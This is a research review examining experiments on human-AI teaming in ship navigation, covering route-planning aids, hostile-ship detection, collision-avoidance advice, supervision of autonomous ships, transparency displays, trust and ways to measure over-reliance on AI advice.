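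Zoubir, Gruner and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomy aweigh*, compared several kinds of rating. They asked 20 seafarers in a bridge simulator and 48 online to plan routes that used as little fuel as possible (the paper's abstract swaps the two numbers). Everyone used a digital chart, a tool that suggested routes, and a version of that tool that let them edit its suggestions. The averages below cover the 18 usable simulator questionnaires and all 48 online ones. Autonomy here means feeling in control of one's own actions.

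| Tool | Usability, 0–100 (simulator / online) | Trust, 1–7 (simulator / online) | Autonomy, 1–6 (simulator / online) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chart | 41.7 / 44.4 | 3.9 / 3.9 | 3.5 / 4.2 |
| Suggested routes | 59.8 / 55.1 | 4.0 / 4.1 | 4.1 / 4.0 |
| Suggested routes with editing | 64.2 / 57.4 | 5.0 / 4.4 | 4.7 / 4.4 |

Zoubir and colleagues conclude that standard interface measures alone did not capture the potential of the editing feature. Their results support a milder version of this claim. Usability rose significantly with editing in both groups, though only by two to four points, while ratings of practical usefulness did not change significantly. The step from the chart to suggested routes shows the limits of measuring usability alone more clearly. Usability rose by 18 and 11 points, but neither trust nor autonomy changed significantly, which a designer who measured only usability would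 not have known.

High usability may not be the right goal. Seafarers often asked for the raw weather data so they could check the suggestions themselves. These checks take time and may make a tool feel less convenient, but they are also how an officer finds a bad suggestion.

Zoubir and colleagues set a task of planning routes to save fuel, but didn't measure whether the planned routes saved any. An officer who edits a suggested route may feel more in control even if the edited route burns more fuel than the original. Running every finished route and the software's unedited suggestion through the same fuel model would have shown whether the editing feature improved the plans.

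## What did laboratory ship tasks find?

In a laboratory task, the researcher programs every ship, so each trial has a known right answer and the researcher can score the aid alone. But these tasks are less realistic than work at sea. The participants in the experiments below were mostly students and online volunteers, and the ships were symbols on a screen.

### One hostile ship among six

*Supporting detection of hostile intentions* (Patton, Wickens and colleagues, 2023) tested 126 people online. Each participant steered a ship among six others, one of which was hostile. The hostile ship either hunted the participant's ship by closing in on it or shadowed it by copying its moves. Of the other five, three headed for fixed points and two patrolled in rectangles. All six moved each time the participant did, and about a quarter of their moves were random, so a hunter sometimes turned away.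 After 5 to 35 moves, the participant named the hostile ship and its behaviour. Guessing would get both right in one trial out of twelve.

The aid was a simple algorithm that counted how many of each ship's moves matched those of a hunter and how many matched those of a shadower. From the sixth move on, it highlighted the most suspicious ship in yellow. Everyone did 8 trials without the aid, 16 with it and 2 more without it. Half the participants also saw a reason for the highlight, such as that ship 2 had shadowed them for 13 of the last 15 moves.

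| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Accuracy in the first 8 trials, without the aid | About 50% |
| Accuracy in the 16 trials with the aid | 75% |
| Accuracy of the aid's highlight | 87% |
| Accuracy in the last 2 trials, without the aid | 50% for those who had seen reasons, 39% for the others |
| Compliance rate, all aided trials | 87% |
| Compliance rate, wrong-advice trials | 71% |

Patton and colleagues had found unaided accuracy of about 50% in earlier experiments, and they put the aid's benefit at about 25%. The human-AI team therefore showed augmentation, meaning it outperformed unaided people, but not complementarity, which would require outperforming the aid alone as well. Participants also needed fewer moves with the aid, about 16 per trial instead of 20.

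The aided trials always came after the unaided ones, so practice could explain some of the gain. Patton and colleagues reject this explanation because accuracy fell below its starting level in the last two trials, a possible sign of lost skill. Their argument is reasonable, but it relies on only two trials per person. A second group that never used the aid would have been a better check.

The size of the gain also depends on what people working alone can see. *How history trails and set size influence detection of hostile intentions* (Patton, Wickens and colleagues, 2022) used nearly the same task without any AI. Drawing each ship's last nine positions on the screen raised accuracy from 57% to 66%. The unaided display in the 2023 study had no trails, so this simple change might have provided part of the aid's benefit.

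### Why the team did worse than the aid

The two compliance rates are enough to estimate how the team underperformed. In 100 aided trials, the aid was right in 87 and wrong in 13. Participants followed it in 87 trials overall, including about 9 (71%) of the 13 where it was wrong. They therefore followed it in about 78 of the 87 trials where it was right.

| | Followed the aid | Rejected the aid | Total |
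|---|---|---|---|
| Aid right | 78 | 9 | 87 |
| Aid wrong | 9 | 4 | 13 |
| Total | 87 | 13 | 100 |

These counts are approximate because they come from averages over people who each had only about two wrong-advice trials, but the imbalance is large. Participants missed the hostile ship in about 9 trials by rejecting correct advice, and could have found it in at most 4 by rejecting wrong advice and then picking the right ship. The team therefore found the hostile ship in at most about 82 trials, five fewer than the aid.

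The compliance rate equals the aid's accuracy only because people rejected nine correct highlights and followed nine wrong ones, so the match is not evidence that they judged well when to trust the aid.

About half of the 12-point gap between the team's 75% and the aid's 87% arises because the team had a harder task, so rejected advice doesn't explain all of it. Participants had to name both the ship and its behaviour, while the aid only highlighted a ship. When participants chose the right ship, they named the right behaviour 93% of the time. A score of 75% on both therefore implies that they found the right ship in about 81% of trials (0.75 / 0.93), which fits the estimated maximum of 82%.

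The algorithm could also have answered that question, since it counted hunting and shadowing moves separately. If it had named the behaviour as accurately as the participants did, it would have scored 0.87 × 0.93 = 81%, still above the team's score. It would have tied with the team if it had named the right behaviour in only 86% of the trials where it found the right ship.

The other weakness of the 87% benchmark is that the aid depended on the participant's moves. Someone who happened to move in the same direction as a patrolling ship made that ship look like a shadower. The participant also decided when to stop, and the aid became more accurate with every move. In simulations with three simple ways of steering, its accuracy levelled off at 94% after about 24 moves, eight more than participants made on average. An aid that chose its own moves and made more of them might therefore have set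 a higher benchmark, but it would have taken longer.

Letting participants choose when to stop could also have inflated the compliance rate. A participant who suspected ship 4 could keep moving until the aid highlighted it, and the trial would count as compliance even though the aid hadn't changed the participant's mind.

A proper AI-alone condition would let the software choose the moves, decide when to stop, and name both the ship and its behaviour. Scoring the behaviour as well would probably lower the aid's 87%, while better-chosen moves and more of them could raise it. The team still did worse than the aid at choosing the ship, where the comparison is fairest.

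### Stated reasons and a harder version

Seeing the aid's reasons raised trust from 5.0 to 5.5 on a seven-point scale but made no detectable difference to accuracy. It also did not significantly change compliance, which on wrong-advice trials was 74% with reasons and 68% without. Participants seemed to read the text at first, since they paused for 2.3 seconds when it appeared, compared with 1.7 seconds at the move before. But the text mostly described what the highlighted ship was doing, which participants could already work out once they knew which ship to watch.

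Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, made the task harder by showing 5 to 20 other ships. The 50 participants were right 26% of the time alone and 43% of the time with a different aid, which used machine learning. By the end of a trial, this aid had highlighted the hostile ship 74% of the time, but it sometimes highlighted several ships at once without identifying which one was hostile, so the 74% can't be used as an AI-alone score. The aid's effect varied widely between people, and 13 of the 50 did worse with it than without it.

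In both versions, participants knew that every trial contained a hostile ship, so they only had to work out which one it was. A naval operator watching mostly innocent traffic also has to decide whether any ship is hostile, and false alarms matter far more there.

### Advice that breaks a familiar rule

In another series of four experiments, students chose a turn to avoid a single ship. Wickens, Fitzgerald and colleagues (2020) reported the first two in *Decision Aiding for Nautical Collision Avoidance*, and Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025) reported the other two in *Transparent systems, opaque results*. The 2025 paper's experiments had already appeared in shorter papers by Pharmer, Wickens and colleagues (2021) and Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2022), in *When Transparency Fails*.

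In the first 2025 experiment, 72 students each completed 40 encounters. Sixteen seconds into an encounter, an aid called Caskade recommended turning left, turning right or staying on course. The student then had eight seconds to choose between holding course and turning 15 or 30 degrees to either side. The aid's advice was right in 28 (87.5%) of the 32 encounters that needed a turn.

Caskade gave each turn three equally weighted penalties, for passing too close, straying from the route and breaking the collision regulations (COLREGs), and recommended the turn with the lower total. Students had learned a simplified version of the COLREGs in which the ship that has to give way turns right and passes behind the other. Caskade sometimes recommended turning left, across the other ship's bow, because the penalties for distance and route outweighed the penalty for breaking the rule.

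Students were reluctant to follow advice to turn left. According to the 2025 article, students in the 2020 research followed 89% of the recommendations to turn right but only 63% of those to turn left. In the first 2025 experiment, the researchers told students that the aid took the rules into account. Those students followed 82% of the correct recommendations to turn right and 61% of the correct ones to turn left.

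Pharmer and colleagues conclude that telling students about the rules made them more willing to turn left. They base this on a 2020 rate of 48%, given elsewhere in the same article. Compared with the 63% rate, there was no increase. The two figures may come from different experiments or sets of trials. Either comparison is between different students in different years, so it can't isolate the effect of the explanation.

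Students who rejected advice to turn left may not have been making a mistake. The scoring formula counted the rejection as one, but Rule 15 discourages crossing ahead of the other vessel, so an officer who refuses such advice may be doing what a court would expect.

Neither 2025 experiment had an unaided condition, so neither can show that people did better with the aid than without it. Pharmer and colleagues note that the aid was only slightly more accurate than unaided people had been in 2020, which left little room for a large benefit.

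The compliance rates do allow a rough comparison with the aid alone. In the first experiment, students followed 72% of correct advice to turn and 68% of wrong advice. If every rejection of wrong advice led to the right turn, they chose the better direction according to the formula in 0.875 × 0.72 + 0.125 × 0.32 = 67% of encounters. The aid recommended that direction in 87.5%. In the second experiment, the researchers lowered the aid's accuracy on turns to 75%, and the same calculation gives about 67% for the students. As in the search for hostile ships, people rejected far more correct advice than wrong advice.

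### Confidence ratings that made no difference

The second 2025 experiment had 56 students, half of whom saw a percentage showing how confident the aid was. The researchers sorted the encounters by how hard it was to tell which turn was safer.

| Difficulty | Encounters | Aid's advice correct | Confidence shown | Compliance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 9 | 100% | 75–80% | 81% |
| Medium | 11 | 73% | 70–74% | 73% |
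| High | 12 | About 59% | 65–69% | 64% |

Students followed the aid less in hard encounters, although Pharmer and colleagues had expected them to rely on it more. The researchers think the students noticed that it made more errors there. Seeing the confidence ratings made no significant difference to compliance, trust or passing distance. Students who saw the ratings followed 61% of the wrong advice, compared with 51% for those who didn't, but with so few people that gap could easily be due to chance.

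This was a weak test of confidence ratings in general. In the easy encounters, the aid was always right but showed only 75–80% confidence. In the hard ones, it was right about 60% of the time and showed 65–69%. A student who took these ratings literally would have seen little reason to treat easy and hard encounters differently. Ratings that matched the aid's real accuracy, say 99% and 60%, might have worked better.

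### Why following and rejecting advice can't be compared directly

Pharmer and colleagues also found that ships passed farther apart when students followed the advice than when they rejected it, and they treat this as evidence that the aid was useful. But the result depends heavily on which encounters are included.

| Encounters | Average passing distance when students followed the advice | When they rejected it |
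|---|---|---|
| First experiment, correct advice to turn | 60.7 pixels | 32.1 pixels |
| First experiment, correct advice to stay on course | 32.9 pixels | 68.9 pixels |
| Second experiment, wrong advice to turn left | 55.9 pixels | 20.7 pixels |
| Second experiment, wrong advice to turn right | 58.2 pixels | 20.9 pixels |

The first row covers only encounters in which the advice was correct, so following it predictably worked better. In the second row, rejecting the advice looks safer because an unnecessary turn usually adds distance. In the last two rows, students surprisingly passed at a much greater distance when they followed advice that the researchers had labelled wrong, possibly because the label came from the combined penalty, so a turn could be wrong overall and still leave more room. The article doesn't explain the result, and until someone does, these encounters are poor evidence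 about whether rejecting the aid's errors made students safer.

Even with perfect labels, the comparison would have a deeper problem. The students decided for themselves when to follow the aid, so the encounters in which they followed it were different from those in which they didn't. Suppose an aid has no effect at all, and students pass safely in 90% of easy encounters and 60% of hard ones whatever they do with its advice. They follow it in 80 of 100 easy encounters and 65 of 100 hard ones, close to the rates in the second experiment. The expected results are then:

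- **Advice followed:** 72 easy and 39 hard encounters end safely, which is 111 out of 145, or 77%.
- **Advice rejected:** 18 easy and 21 hard encounters end safely, which is 39 out of 55, or 71%.

The useless aid appears to add six percentage points because students rejected it more often in encounters that were harder anyway. Differences between students can also make an aid look more useful than it is. In the first 2025 experiment, students who complied more had higher total scores (a correlation of 0.62), but this may be because careful students both complied more and scored higher. The total score was also based on the same three things as the aid's formula, which gave an advantage to anyone who followed the aid.

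In the dissertation experiment, the difference in accuracy with and without the aid depended on the comparison used. When participants could switch the aid on or off, those who switched it on were right 47% of the time and those who left it off 19%, a difference of 28 points. When everyone worked first without the aid and then with it, the difference was 17 points. The second comparison is still limited by its fixed order, but it includes the same people in both conditions.

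A randomised test would turn the aid on or off by chance and compare all the trials in each condition, including those in which people ignored the advice. This measures the effect of providing the aid, which is what an owner has to decide on, since nobody can guarantee that an officer will follow its advice.

### A baseline taken before the AI arrives

In *Human Autonomy Teaming and AI Metacognition in Maritime Threat Assessment*, Schulze, Gallant and colleagues (2026) first measured how people performed without AI. They plan to add Cognitive Shadow, a decision aid that learns to imitate how people make judgements. No participant had used it yet, so habits learned from it could not affect their unaided scores.

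The analysis covers 35 people, mostly students, who each completed a training session and three surveillance scenarios in varying order. Each scenario lasted 12 minutes and had 30 ships or other contacts to label friendly, uncertain or suspect. The right label depended on how many of seven features (AIS being switched off, for example) looked suspicious. Up to two meant friendly, three or four meant uncertain, and five or more meant suspect. The features changed twice during each scenario, so an early label could become wrong.

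Average accuracy in the three scenarios was 80%, 77% and 85%. When participants called a contact suspect, they were right at least 93% of the time, but they found only 60% to 75% of the suspects. In most of their errors, they rated a contact as less threatening than it was. An aid that corrected this tendency could be valuable to a navy even if it raised overall accuracy by only a few points.

Comparing later participants with this baseline will need care. The third scenario was significantly easier than the other two, so each scenario should be compared separately. The researchers excluded four people with unusually low scores, which raised the human-alone average. If an aid lifts similar people above the cut-off, they will stay in the aided group, and the aid will look less helpful than it is. Randomly assigning new participants to work with or without the AI would be safer than relying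 on a group tested earlier.

A full test will also need to score Cognitive Shadow alone on the same contacts. A short program that counted the suspicious features would label every contact correctly, so no team could do better. Cognitive Shadow will instead learn from people's decisions, and Schulze and colleagues collected the baseline data partly to train it. If it learns the participants' habit of underrating threats, it may miss many of the suspects they miss.

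## What did simulator tests with trained navigators find?

A full-mission simulator reproduces a ship's bridge, with working instruments and moving traffic outside the windows. Most of the tests below used one, and their participants had trained as navigators or traffic operators, so their decisions are better evidence of how people act on a real watch than the decisions of students steering symbols on a screen. But the samples are often smaller, and it is harder to judge which decisions were right.

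### Accept the proposal or take over

The Norwegian experiment with a mock-up collision-avoidance system, described earlier, comes closest to having people supervise autonomous ships from a remote centre. Madsen and colleagues told seven final-year deck officer students, all with at least two years at sea, that they were ashore and in charge of eight ships. When a ship needed attention, the participant went to its simulated bridge and saw the system's proposed route on the electronic chart. The autopilot would start to follow that route after one to two minutes unless the participant took over.

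The scenarios came from real ferry traffic in a Norwegian fjord. A later analysis, which appears to cover the same runs, compared the participants' choices with the judgement of three independent experts on whether each scenario needed an intervention.

Seven participants each completed eight scenarios, for a total of 56 runs. They missed as many necessary interventions as they made unnecessary ones, and they intervened correctly as often as they correctly left the system alone. So 28 runs needed an intervention and 28 did not, which means that four of the eight scenarios needed one.

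| Who decides | Share of correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Nobody, so the AI always acts alone | 50% |
| Someone who always intervenes | 50% |
| The participant who intervened in seven scenarios | 62.5% |
| The participant who intervened in two scenarios | Between 50% and 75% |
| All seven participants together | At most 75% |

The participant who intervened seven times overrode all four poor proposals but also three of the four good ones. This participant therefore made five correct decisions out of eight, only one more than never intervening would have produced.

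The last row follows from the errors. Five participants intervened needlessly in Scenario 5, and the participant who intervened seven times also did so needlessly in at least two other scenarios, so there were at least seven needless interventions. There were as many missed interventions as needless ones, so at least 14 of the 56 decisions were wrong and at most 42 were correct.

The script set the AI's 50%, so the figure doesn't measure how well real software performs. If far fewer proposals were poor, a supervisor who overrode good ones as often as these participants did would do worse than the AI alone.

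### When taking over made things worse

Participants did best in Scenario 8, where all seven intervened and the experts agreed that they should. They did worst in Scenario 5, where the experts thought no intervention was necessary but five of the seven participants took over, so accuracy was 0.29. Two of the five then steered into a close-quarters situation. In interviews afterwards, they were unaware of this and thought they had handled the encounter well.

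Scenario 5 was confusing partly because a ferry gave way to a larger cruise ship, even though Rule 15 made the ferry the stand-on vessel. A participant who expected the ferry to follow the rule could easily have misjudged where it would go. The two close-quarters situations support the experts' view in those runs, but the other three interventions may have been harmless.

The score covers only the choice to intervene, so taking over from a poor proposal counts as correct even if the participant's own manoeuvre is worse. The score can also be too harsh. Several participants who intervened needlessly said they just wanted to carry out the manoeuvre as quickly as possible. Some of them may have agreed with the system about everything except the timing. A button for starting the proposed manoeuvre immediately would have distinguished these cases from real disagreements.

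A score based on collisions would have given the AI alone a perfect record in all eight scenarios, because none of its poor proposals would have caused a collision. At best, supervisors could then have matched that record.

Participants also rated how easily they could understand the system's suggestions, averaging 59 out of 100. The later analysis found no clear link between these ratings and either accuracy or how often people intervened, but with seven participants, only a very strong link would have been detectable. Still, the result is a reason not to treat a supervisor's feeling of understanding as evidence of good supervision. Two participants said they had seen no misleading suggestions, although half of the suggestions were poor.

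Most of the difficulty came from encounters with several ships. In one, two ships approached from starboard. The proposed route would have taken the participants' ship astern of the first and then to port, to leave more room for the second, but it seemed to turn to port and pass ahead of both. Participants could not see the reason for the route from the line on the chart. All seven asked for a way to play the traffic forward and see how the manoeuvre would end.

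The experiment ran only the combined condition. The AI-alone score can be calculated from the script, but no participant steered without a proposal, so the experiment could test neither augmentation nor complementarity. To add a human-alone condition, the researchers would have to remove the line from the chart and have the experts judge the resulting manoeuvre in all three conditions, because a person who sees no proposal cannot accept or reject one.

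### Did Wärtsilä's advice change what navigators did?

The Swedish experiment with Wärtsilä's decision aid, AIM, at Chalmers University of Technology included navigators working without AI. Seven of its 19 participants were fourth-year students, and the others included working officers, pilots and teachers. Before the test, 15 felt positive or very positive about decision support and none felt negative, so they may have been more open to it than seafarers in general.

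Weber and colleagues compared what the navigators planned, what AIM suggested at the start and what the ships then did. Most of these comparisons combined aided and unaided runs.

| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Navigator and AIM chose the same ship as the main one to avoid | 44 of 56 (79%) |
| Navigator's plan was almost the same as AIM's main suggestion | 17 of 55 (31%) |
| Navigator planned the same kind of manoeuvre, but possibly later and larger | 23 of 55 (42%) |
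| Navigator followed their own plan, at least roughly | 51 of 58 (88%) |
| Navigator correctly predicted another ship's manoeuvre, at least roughly | 67 of 109 (61%) |
| AIM probably changed what the navigator did | 11 of 29 (38%) |

Adding the second and third rows gives the 73% agreement between navigators and AIM. More than half of that agreement comes from counting an early, small turn and a later, larger one as the same answer. Counting them together is reasonable for judging whether AIM's approach is similar to a navigator's, but the two turns could score differently for safety or delay.

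Some of the agreement may also be due to AIM itself. Weber and colleagues give two accounts of the procedure. In one, the instructor switched AIM on after the navigators had written down their plans. In the other, navigators in the aided runs could consult AIM while planning. If they did, their plans were not independent of its suggestions.

The last row is the closest the experiment came to measuring an effect on behaviour. The researchers judged AIM's influence likely when a navigator departed from the original plan and did what AIM suggested. But navigators also adjust their plans as the traffic develops, and some of those changes will match AIM's suggestion by chance. Weber and colleagues could have used the unaided runs to estimate how often this happens, but they did not report that comparison. If unaided navigators also switched from their plan to what AIM would have suggested in about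 38% of runs, the aid probably had no effect.

The study also did not compare how safely ships passed with and without AIM. It reports that wrong predictions about other ships never led to an unsafe situation. If nearly every run was safe, counting dangerous passes could not have shown a benefit, and a future test would need more difficult traffic or a finer measure, such as passing distance.

### A turn that only one navigator considered

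In one scenario off Halland, on the Swedish coast, AIM and the navigators reasoned differently. A ship called Alpha was overtaking Charlie, about 3 miles away, while Bravo approached head-on from about 12 miles. Alpha had land to starboard.

AIM's main suggestion for Alpha was a turn to port, which only one participant had considered. Weber and colleagues point out that this could break Rule 14, which tells ships meeting head-on to turn to starboard. They add that it could also be good seamanship at such a distance, because it keeps Alpha away from land and traffic. AIM suggested that Bravo turn to starboard. If both ships had followed AIM's suggestions, they might have created a new crossing situation.

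Most navigators seem to have relied on Bravo to turn far enough to starboard that Alpha could overtake Charlie on the port side. AIM could not include that turn in its plan because it assumes that other ships hold their course and speed. Weber and colleagues note that the navigators' solution might break the COLREGs.

An AI-alone condition would have shown how AIM's own solution turned out. The researchers originally planned to include autonomous ships but decided to use the simulator time for people. They could still run this condition, because AIM's main suggestion is the manoeuvre it would carry out if it controlled the ship. They would have to decide who steers the other two ships, since AIM might perform differently among human navigators than among copies of itself.

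There is weak evidence that people would find such a ship hard to predict. Navigators' expectations of the other ships matched AIM's main suggestion for those ships in 56 of 110 cases (51%), and matched what the human navigators actually did in 61%. The two figures use different standards for a match, so the gap is only suggestive. Most navigators whose predictions were wrong still kept to their plans with small adjustments, so the errors mattered less than one might expect.

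### What navigators said about the advice

In the interviews, navigators described AIM as a "buddy", a "co-pilot" and a "thought checker". Those who disagreed with a suggestion in the first few minutes tended to dismiss AIM as useless or even dangerous, while those whose own plan it confirmed early on seemed to tolerate odd suggestions later. If this effect is real, navigators could reject wrong advice at the start of a watch but accept the same advice an hour later, so experimenters should vary when it appears.

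The navigators expected AIM to be less useful in busy traffic, where they preferred to use the radar and look out of the window. But the Norwegian participants made their worst decisions in complex encounters. Officers may therefore want less help from AIM in the situations where they need it most, though they may be right that its advice is weaker there.

Some navigators also misunderstood some of AIM's options. AIM could offer a full 360-degree turn as a last resort, but it didn't label this as an emergency manoeuvre, and some navigators thought it was as valid as the other options. Testing the AI alone would not have revealed this problem, because the software would carry out its main suggestion without anyone having to interpret the alternatives.

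### Does showing the system's reasoning help?

The requests for clearer reasons concern transparency, which means showing what the system perceives, what it plans and why. *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload* (van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues, 2024) reported an experiment in which 34 navigators interpreted the display of an autonomous collision- and grounding-avoidance system. The experiment used 16 traffic situations, some simple and some complex, and four levels of transparency that differed in how much they showed of the system's decisions, planned actions, reasoning and input data.

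More transparency improved situation awareness without increasing mental workload. Complex traffic reduced situation awareness overall, but transparency cancelled this effect for one part of situation awareness, understanding what was going on. This is encouraging because it was in complex traffic that the Norwegian participants struggled to see why the system had chosen a route.

Navigators took longer to understand the system's decisions and planned actions when the display also showed its reasoning. The related thesis, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, summarises the results as effects on situation awareness and task performance but not on workload. Not all of these effects were improvements, because comprehension was slower. Van de Merwe and colleagues warn developers to be careful with transparency in time-critical uses. A supervisor with 60 seconds may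 have to choose between reading the system's reasons and looking at the traffic.

The experiment compared versions of the combined human-AI condition with one another. Participants acted as supervisors, as planned in *Operationalising Automation Transparency for Maritime Collision Avoidance*, and their task was to understand the system. Better understanding should help a supervisor catch a bad manoeuvre, but the results don't show how often supervisors did so. Navigators were better informed with a more transparent system than with a less transparent one, but navigators steering the ship themselves might have been better informed than either group.

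*Improving decision transparency in autonomous maritime collision avoidance* (Madsen, Brandsæter and colleagues, 2025) reported less consistent results. Nautical students and licensed navigators tried display layers with labels, diagrams and simulations, and the researchers measured their situation awareness by freezing the simulator and asking questions. Participants preferred the layers that helped them anticipate what would happen next, which fits the Norwegian students' request for a preview and the Swedish navigators' liking for the one in AIM. But the layers did not improve all parts of situation awareness, and the researchers saw a tendency towards passive decisions.

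Under supervised autonomy, a display that makes people more passive moves the team's score towards the AI's. This helps if people had been overriding the AI when it was right, but does harm if they stop correcting its errors. Situation-awareness scores cannot show which of these happened, so a transparency experiment also needs to count correct and needless interventions at each level of transparency.

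### Explanations that always support the proposal

An explanation can also compare the AI's manoeuvre with one the officer might have preferred. In *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?*, Jose, Madsen and colleagues (2026) built a display that makes this comparison for a planner. The planner gives each possible manoeuvre penalties for factors such as collision risk, breaking the COLREGs and leaving the planned course, then chooses the manoeuvre with the lowest total.

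To explain its choice, the software compares the proposal with the original route and with one alternative, such as a turn to port. For each kind of cost, it calculates

advantage = cost of the alternative − cost of the proposal

and displays the one with the largest advantage. Suppose the proposal costs 2 for collision risk and 3 for leaving the course, while the alternative costs 9 and 1. The advantages are 7 and −2, so the officer reads that the proposal keeps a safer distance. The display does not mention that the alternative stays closer to the planned course.

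This keeps the text short, but it also means every explanation favours the proposal. If the planner has predicted another ship's path incorrectly, the display will still present the proposal's supposed advantage. Wrong-advice trials could test whether such explanations help officers catch mistakes or make mistakes more convincing, but Jose and colleagues did not include wrong advice as a separate condition.

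The participants were four experienced mariners who held or had held management-level deck officer certificates. Each watched videos of four encounters, which they could pause and rewind, and decided whether to accept the proposed manoeuvre.

| Encounter | Accepted | Declined |
|---|---|---|
| One ship, head-on | 4 | 0 |
| One ship, crossing | 4 | 0 |
| Two ships, both head-on | 1 | 3 |
| Two ships, both crossing | 3 | 1 |

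All four declined proposals came from encounters with two ships. In the head-on encounter with two ships, three of the four officers wanted to contact the other vessels and choose a manoeuvre that breaks a COLREGs rule. The explanation was of little use to them because the planner compared routes on the assumption that ships would not communicate, and none of its costs represented an agreement between ships.

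It is unclear whether the three were right to decline. The other ships in the videos always moved in straight lines and could not answer a call. The Dover radio calls described earlier included both useful agreements and misunderstandings. In the Chalmers experiment, navigators had working radios and real people on the other bridges, but almost never used the radio to resolve an encounter. Officers may therefore act differently on a bridge than they say they would when shown a video. A test that includes radio calls would need other ships that can answer and change course.

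The officers generally rated the explanations as useful but indicated that reading them could slow their reactions. One ignored the text in the first encounter because the route was clear enough without it. Another thought explanations could speed up reactions when several ships were involved. Jose and colleagues suggest showing explanations on demand. Every participant saw explanations in every encounter, so the study cannot show whether they changed any decision. It also tested only officers and AI together, not either alone, and did not score performance.

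### Trust during the manoeuvre

*Experimental trust dynamics modelling in supervised autonomous ship navigation in collision avoidance* (Song, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2025) studied how much 26 participants with different levels of maritime experience trusted an autonomous ship as it avoided a vessel approaching from starboard. Their trust grew slowly while the ship sailed normally, fell sharply when it chose and carried out its manoeuvre, and partly recovered at the end.

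A single questionnaire after the run would miss that fall in trust, which comes just when a supervisor has to decide whether to intervene. Participants placed more trust in manoeuvres that followed the rules and were well timed. Acting too early or at the last moment lowered trust.

The finding about early action may help explain the disagreements with AIM. The Chalmers researchers set AIM to warn 24 minutes ahead so that a suggestion would be ready when each run began, and many navigators planned the same kind of manoeuvre for later. A supervisor might override a sound manoeuvre only because it comes earlier than expected. Researchers could test this by showing different supervisors the same manoeuvre at different times. The trust results alone cannot settle the question, because Song and colleagues studied how people felt about the ship's actions, not whether a team avoided collisions better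 than a person or the AI alone.

### Operators watching traffic from shore

Vessel traffic services are shore stations that monitor ships in busy waters and give them information or warnings by radio. Their operators track many ships at once, as a naval operator does, but cannot steer any of them.

*Towards an understanding of the consequences of technology-driven decision support* (Aylward, 2022) includes simulator research in which 16 of these operators worked with VHF radio only and with radio plus new digital services for exchanging information between ships and shore. One measure was the number of direct contacts between ship and shore in each condition.

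A change in the number of contacts is hard to interpret. Fewer calls could mean that the operator already had the necessary information or failed to warn someone. To show a benefit, an experiment would have to count how many ships in danger received a useful warning in time, and how many ships received a warning they did not need. Weber and colleagues, who review the same project, report that users found several services useful, but that the services changed working practices in ways that could affect safety, workload and communication.

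This work compared people with and without support, so it could in principle show augmentation. It has no natural AI-alone condition because services that exchange information do not decide which ship to warn. With software that issues its own warnings, researchers could also compare the human-AI team with the AI alone.

### Which conditions did the studies run?

None of the results above compares the human alone, the AI alone and the two together on the same measure. The Chalmers experiment came closest, since it tested navigators with and without the system, and the system's main suggestion could have been used to steer the ship. The review by Zhang and colleagues includes other simulator experiments not listed here, several of them combined with surveys or interviews.

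| Study | Participants | Conditions run | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Madsen and colleagues, Norwegian supervision experiment | 7 deck officer students | Combined; the script fixes the AI-alone score at 50% | Correct and needless interventions, opinions |
| Weber and colleagues and Aylward and colleagues, AIM experiment | 19 navigators, including 7 students | Human alone (30 trials) and combined (33 trials) | Agreement with AIM, changes of plan, opinions |
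| van de Merwe and colleagues | 34 navigators | Combined, at four levels of transparency | Situation awareness, workload, time to understand |
| Madsen and colleagues, 2025 experiment | Nautical students and licensed navigators | Combined, with different display layers | Situation awareness, satisfaction |
| Jose and colleagues | 4 experienced officers | Combined, using videos | Accepted and declined proposals, opinions |
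| Song and colleagues | 26 people with varied maritime experience | Autonomous ship under human observation | Trust at each stage |
| Aylward, traffic-service research | 16 traffic-service operators | Operators with radio only and with added digital services | Contacts between ship and shore, opinions |

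## How can over-reliance be measured?

Several of the simulator studies counted how often navigators accepted an AI's proposal. Those counts don't show whether a bad proposal led anyone into a mistake they would otherwise have avoided.

Over-reliance means following the AI when it is wrong, whatever the reason. For example, the AI might advise holding course while a ship on the starboard bow closes on a steady compass bearing, and the officer holds course. One possible cause is automation bias, where the officer sees the advice and doesn't bother to check the bearing. But an officer who checked the bearing and misread it would make the same mistake without any automation bias.

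Complacency means monitoring an automated system too little, usually because it has worked well so far. A supervisor ashore who looks at a ship's radar picture every twenty minutes instead of every five may be complacent even if nothing goes wrong on that watch. Errors are therefore a poor measure of complacency, and researchers need to record what the supervisor looks at and how often.

Researchers also distinguish two kinds of error. An error of commission is acting on a false recommendation, such as turning to port because the AI wrongly shows clear water there. An error of omission is missing something because the AI did not flag it, such as a small wooden boat with a poor radar echo and no AIS. Omissions are easy to overlook in an experiment because a compliance rate usually counts only the advice the AI gave. In the collision-avoidance experiments by Pharmer and colleagues, for example,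 the aid never wrongly advised staying on course, so nobody could miss a danger by trusting such advice.

People can look at the right instruments and still make errors of commission. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, suggest that some people skip part of the checking, some see the contradictory information but discount it, and some look at it without taking it in. An eye tracker would detect the skipped checks but might miss the other two problems.

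### How many errors does the advice cause?

The compliance rate on wrong-advice trials counts both officers who were misled by the AI and officers who would have made the same mistake alone. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, consider this distinction important ethically as well as for measurement. An AI does harm when it leads a competent person into an error, but only fails to help when it doesn't correct someone who was already wrong.

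The experimenter therefore needs some people to face the same cases without advice:

Effect of wrong advice = error rate with wrong advice − error rate with no advice

Suppose 100 officers face a difficult crossing encounter with wrong advice, and 45 of them choose an unsafe manoeuvre. Another 100 face the same encounter without advice, and 30 choose an unsafe manoeuvre. The advice accounts for 45% − 30% = 15 percentage points, or a third of the errors in the advised group. Even with groups this large, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 2 to 28 points.

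The 15 points are a net effect. The advice may have misled 20 officers and made 5 others suspicious enough to look again and avoid a mistake. Counting the specific error that the AI recommended also helps. If the AI wrongly advised a turn to port and most of the unaided errors were failures to turn at all, the advice may have misled far more than 15 officers, because many of them would have made a different mistake without it.

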